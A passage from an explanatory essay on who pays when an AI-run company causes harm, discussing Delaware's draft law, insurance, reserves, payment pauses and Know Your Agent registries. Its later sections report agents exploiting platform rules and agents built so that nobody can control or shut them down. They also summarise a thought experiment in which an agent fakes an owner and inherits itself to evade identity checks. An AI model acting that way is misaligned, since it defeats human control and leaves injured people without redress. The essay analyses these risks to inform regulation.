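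The owners' shield probably has the better chance in court, because reading the duty to add capital as covering damages would defeat the main purpose of the new type of company. But this is far from certain, and Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the protection they expect. The legislature could settle the question in one sentence by stating whether the duty covers damages.

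Even if the shield prevails, the neighbour's lawyers could try to get round it by finding liabilities that the AIC overlooked before it hired the electrician. Another $20,000 would make it fail the test, and bad wiring in an earlier kitchen could easily have created that much. Under section 81-303, a failed test only allows the neighbour to argue that the AIC was the owner's tool or agent, and she would still have to win that argument. In Fortune (2026), Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make the loss of protection sound automatic when they write that the owner loses it by failing "to capitalize the company".

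The exception for a "willful violation of law" may help her more. The draft defines this to include cases where the violator "should have known" that the conduct was of a prohibited kind, which is much closer to carelessness than the usual meaning of "willful". If hiring an unlicensed electrician was illegal, she could argue that the owner used the AIC to break the law, but an owner who left the choice to the agent would have a reasonable answer.

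Even if she wins against the owner, she might not get paid. During the trial programme, the owner would have to be a company or another entity, so a wealthy business could create an LLC with few assets to own the AIC. Applicants must show that they have enough capital, but the draft doesn't plainly require the owner to keep it. The owner also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the owner can normally sue in the AIC's name, so these duties are of little use to anyone else.

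Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that he hoped officials would be reluctant to admit high-risk businesses. That reluctance would matter a great deal because members of Delaware's AI subcommittee have named health care among the fields they want to help, according to Delaware Public Media, and a medical mistake could easily be expensive.

### Insurance and locked reserves

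Compulsory insurance would make the wording of the shield matter much less. With a $1 million policy and a $10,000 deductible, the AIC would pay the neighbour $10,000 and its insurer would pay the other $490,000. Governments already require insurance where people are likely to get hurt. British employers, for example, must have at least £5 million of cover for injuries to their staff. The Delaware draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it, and the clause concerns insurance that protects the AIC and others from liability connected with the owner's role.

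Insurers would have a good reason to inspect the agent before covering it, but they may not want the business. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as an entirely new challenge for companies that insure directors and officers. Liability policies also usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended, and the draft presumes that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts. That presumption is meant to help the neighbour, but it might give the insurer an excuse not to pay her. A law requiring insurance should prevent insurers from refusing to pay on that basis.

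A reserve is simpler. The kitchen charity could lock $100,000 in a smart contract, where the agent couldn't spend it and only an award signed by an arbitrator would release it. This is safer for claimants than Delaware's minimum capital, which the agent can spend and the owner then has to replace. But somebody still has to choose an honest arbitrator, and $100,000 won't cover a $500,000 injury.

The Delaware draft would discourage reserves for victims. Its definition of cash excludes bank balances that are "pledged as collateral or otherwise restricted", so these reserves might not count towards the minimum. Stablecoins may not count either, since the definition covers money, currency and bank balances. A charity with $100,000 locked in a contract could need another $100,000 in an ordinary account. The legislature could fix this by counting reserves that only claimants can draw on.

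### Pausing payments and asking a human

The power to pause payments can be used to prevent a loss, but not to recover money already sent. If the treasury contract delays each payment by three days, a donor who notices that the agent is about to send $25,000 to an unknown wallet can alert a guardian who has the power to block the payment. After the payment goes through, the guardian can only protect the remaining funds.

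Pausing can also hurt people. If the guardian freezes the whole treasury over one suspicious invoice, the cooks may not get their wages. It would be better to block only the disputed payment, and to let the block expire after a week unless a second person confirms it.

The Northfield school would get more from an appeal to a human reviewer. European data protection law already gives individuals some protection against important decisions made entirely by software, including, in many cases, a right to human review. A mother whom the agent refused a monthly grant might be able to use that right, but the school couldn't, because only individuals have it.

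An AI-run charity could voluntarily offer schools the same kind of review. The reviewer would need to see the whole application, have the power to reverse the decision, and have some money left to award. If the agent made 2,000 decisions a day and 5 per cent of applicants appealed, reviewing the appeals at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours a day, or roughly five full-time staff. That is a substantial expense for a charity that chose an agent to save money, but much cheaper than having people make all 2,000 decisions.

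### Know Your Agent

All these remedies are easier to use if the injured person can find out who is behind the agent. Banks must already verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and "Know Your Agent" would extend the idea to software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists it among the ways to keep agents accountable, along with passing difficult cases to humans and deciding in advance who bears liability. In Gong's scheme, the agent does the work but a person or an institution remains legally responsible.

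In a typical design, a registrar checks who is responsible for an agent and issues a credential much like those in Arbel and colleagues' A-corp proposal. The registrar can also withdraw the credential, which is the most useful feature for a regulator. If the registrar cancels the kitchen agent's credential at 10.00, a supplier that checks at 10.05 will refuse to deal with it. A payment made at 9.55 still stands, and a supplier that never checks won't know about the cancellation.

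Such checks would be easiest to introduce at banks. Gong points out that a software agent can't become a counterparty in ordinary finance until firms have opened an account, screened the customer and settled who is liable. On a public blockchain, a program can open a wallet and start trading without any of this, so the agents that most need checking are the least likely to be checked.

### Agents that hold their own keys

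Some developers have tried to build agents that nobody, including the developers, can control. The agent runs inside secure hardware, which creates the private key to its wallet and never reveals it. The developer can't take the money, sign a payment or read the agent's memory.

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is the best-known attempt to create AI agents that support themselves. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes its agents as language models with their own wallets and social media accounts. They issue tokens to pay their running costs, and they create successor agents. An earlier study of the system recorded agents exploiting the platform's rules, becoming different from their predecessors, and dying out when they couldn't earn enough. This is decent evidence that software can hold money and support itself for a while, but not that such an agent has injured anybody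 or survived a serious attempt to stop it.

People can still have some control over an agent after its key is sealed. Secure hardware can stop the machine's operator from reading the key, but the operator can still unplug the machine. The developer may also have kept the power to update the program, which an attestation and the published code might reveal. If the agent uses a closed model, the model's provider can cut off its access. An agent with an open-weight model and copies on several networks would be much harder to stop, since somebody would have to find and unplug every copy.

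Hu and Fangting expect control to move to companies at the edges of the system, which can refuse to deal with an agent. Suppose the kitchen charity's founder sealed the agent's key in this way and then died, leaving the agent with $120,000 in stablecoins and $80,000 in ether. A court could order the company that issues the stablecoins to freeze them, and some issuers can cancel frozen coins and give replacements to a victim. No company issues ether, so the court could not order an issuer to freeze it. The neighbour would have to wait for the agent to send its ether to an exchange that obeys the court. Ethereum's users are very unlikely to rewrite the ledger because of one fire, although they could in theory, as most of them agreed to do after the theft from The DAO.

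Freezing the agent's income might eventually stop it, because it has to pay for computing. But Hu and Fangting point out that anyone can restart a bankrupt agent, even decades later, by sending money to its wallet.

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, shows how courts have dealt with software that nobody can switch off. It isn't an AI agent, but parts of it run on smart contracts that no one can change. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, and the company behind the stablecoin USDC froze coins at the sanctioned addresses. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can own or control aren't property under the sanctions law. The contracts kept running throughout. The authorities had more success against one of the developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring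 to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on two more serious charges.

Hu and Fangting explore a different solution in a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a human heir. They then look for ways to defeat it. In the last one, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks, invents an owner and inherits itself. They worked out these moves in dialogue with language models, so this is a thought experiment and provides little evidence of how likely such a fraud is. The fraud would, however, exploit a real weakness in Know Your Agent, which is only as reliable as its check that the responsible person exists.

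Hu and Fangting also compare these agents to feral animals. Owners are legally responsible for their animals, but usually nobody is responsible for a wild one, and many countries punish people who abandon a pet. A legislature could similarly make anyone who releases an agent without a means of stopping it liable for whatever it does. The neighbour could then claim against the founder's estate even while the agent was still running. If the founder had been anonymous or had left no money, the neighbour would get only what the stablecoin company had frozen.
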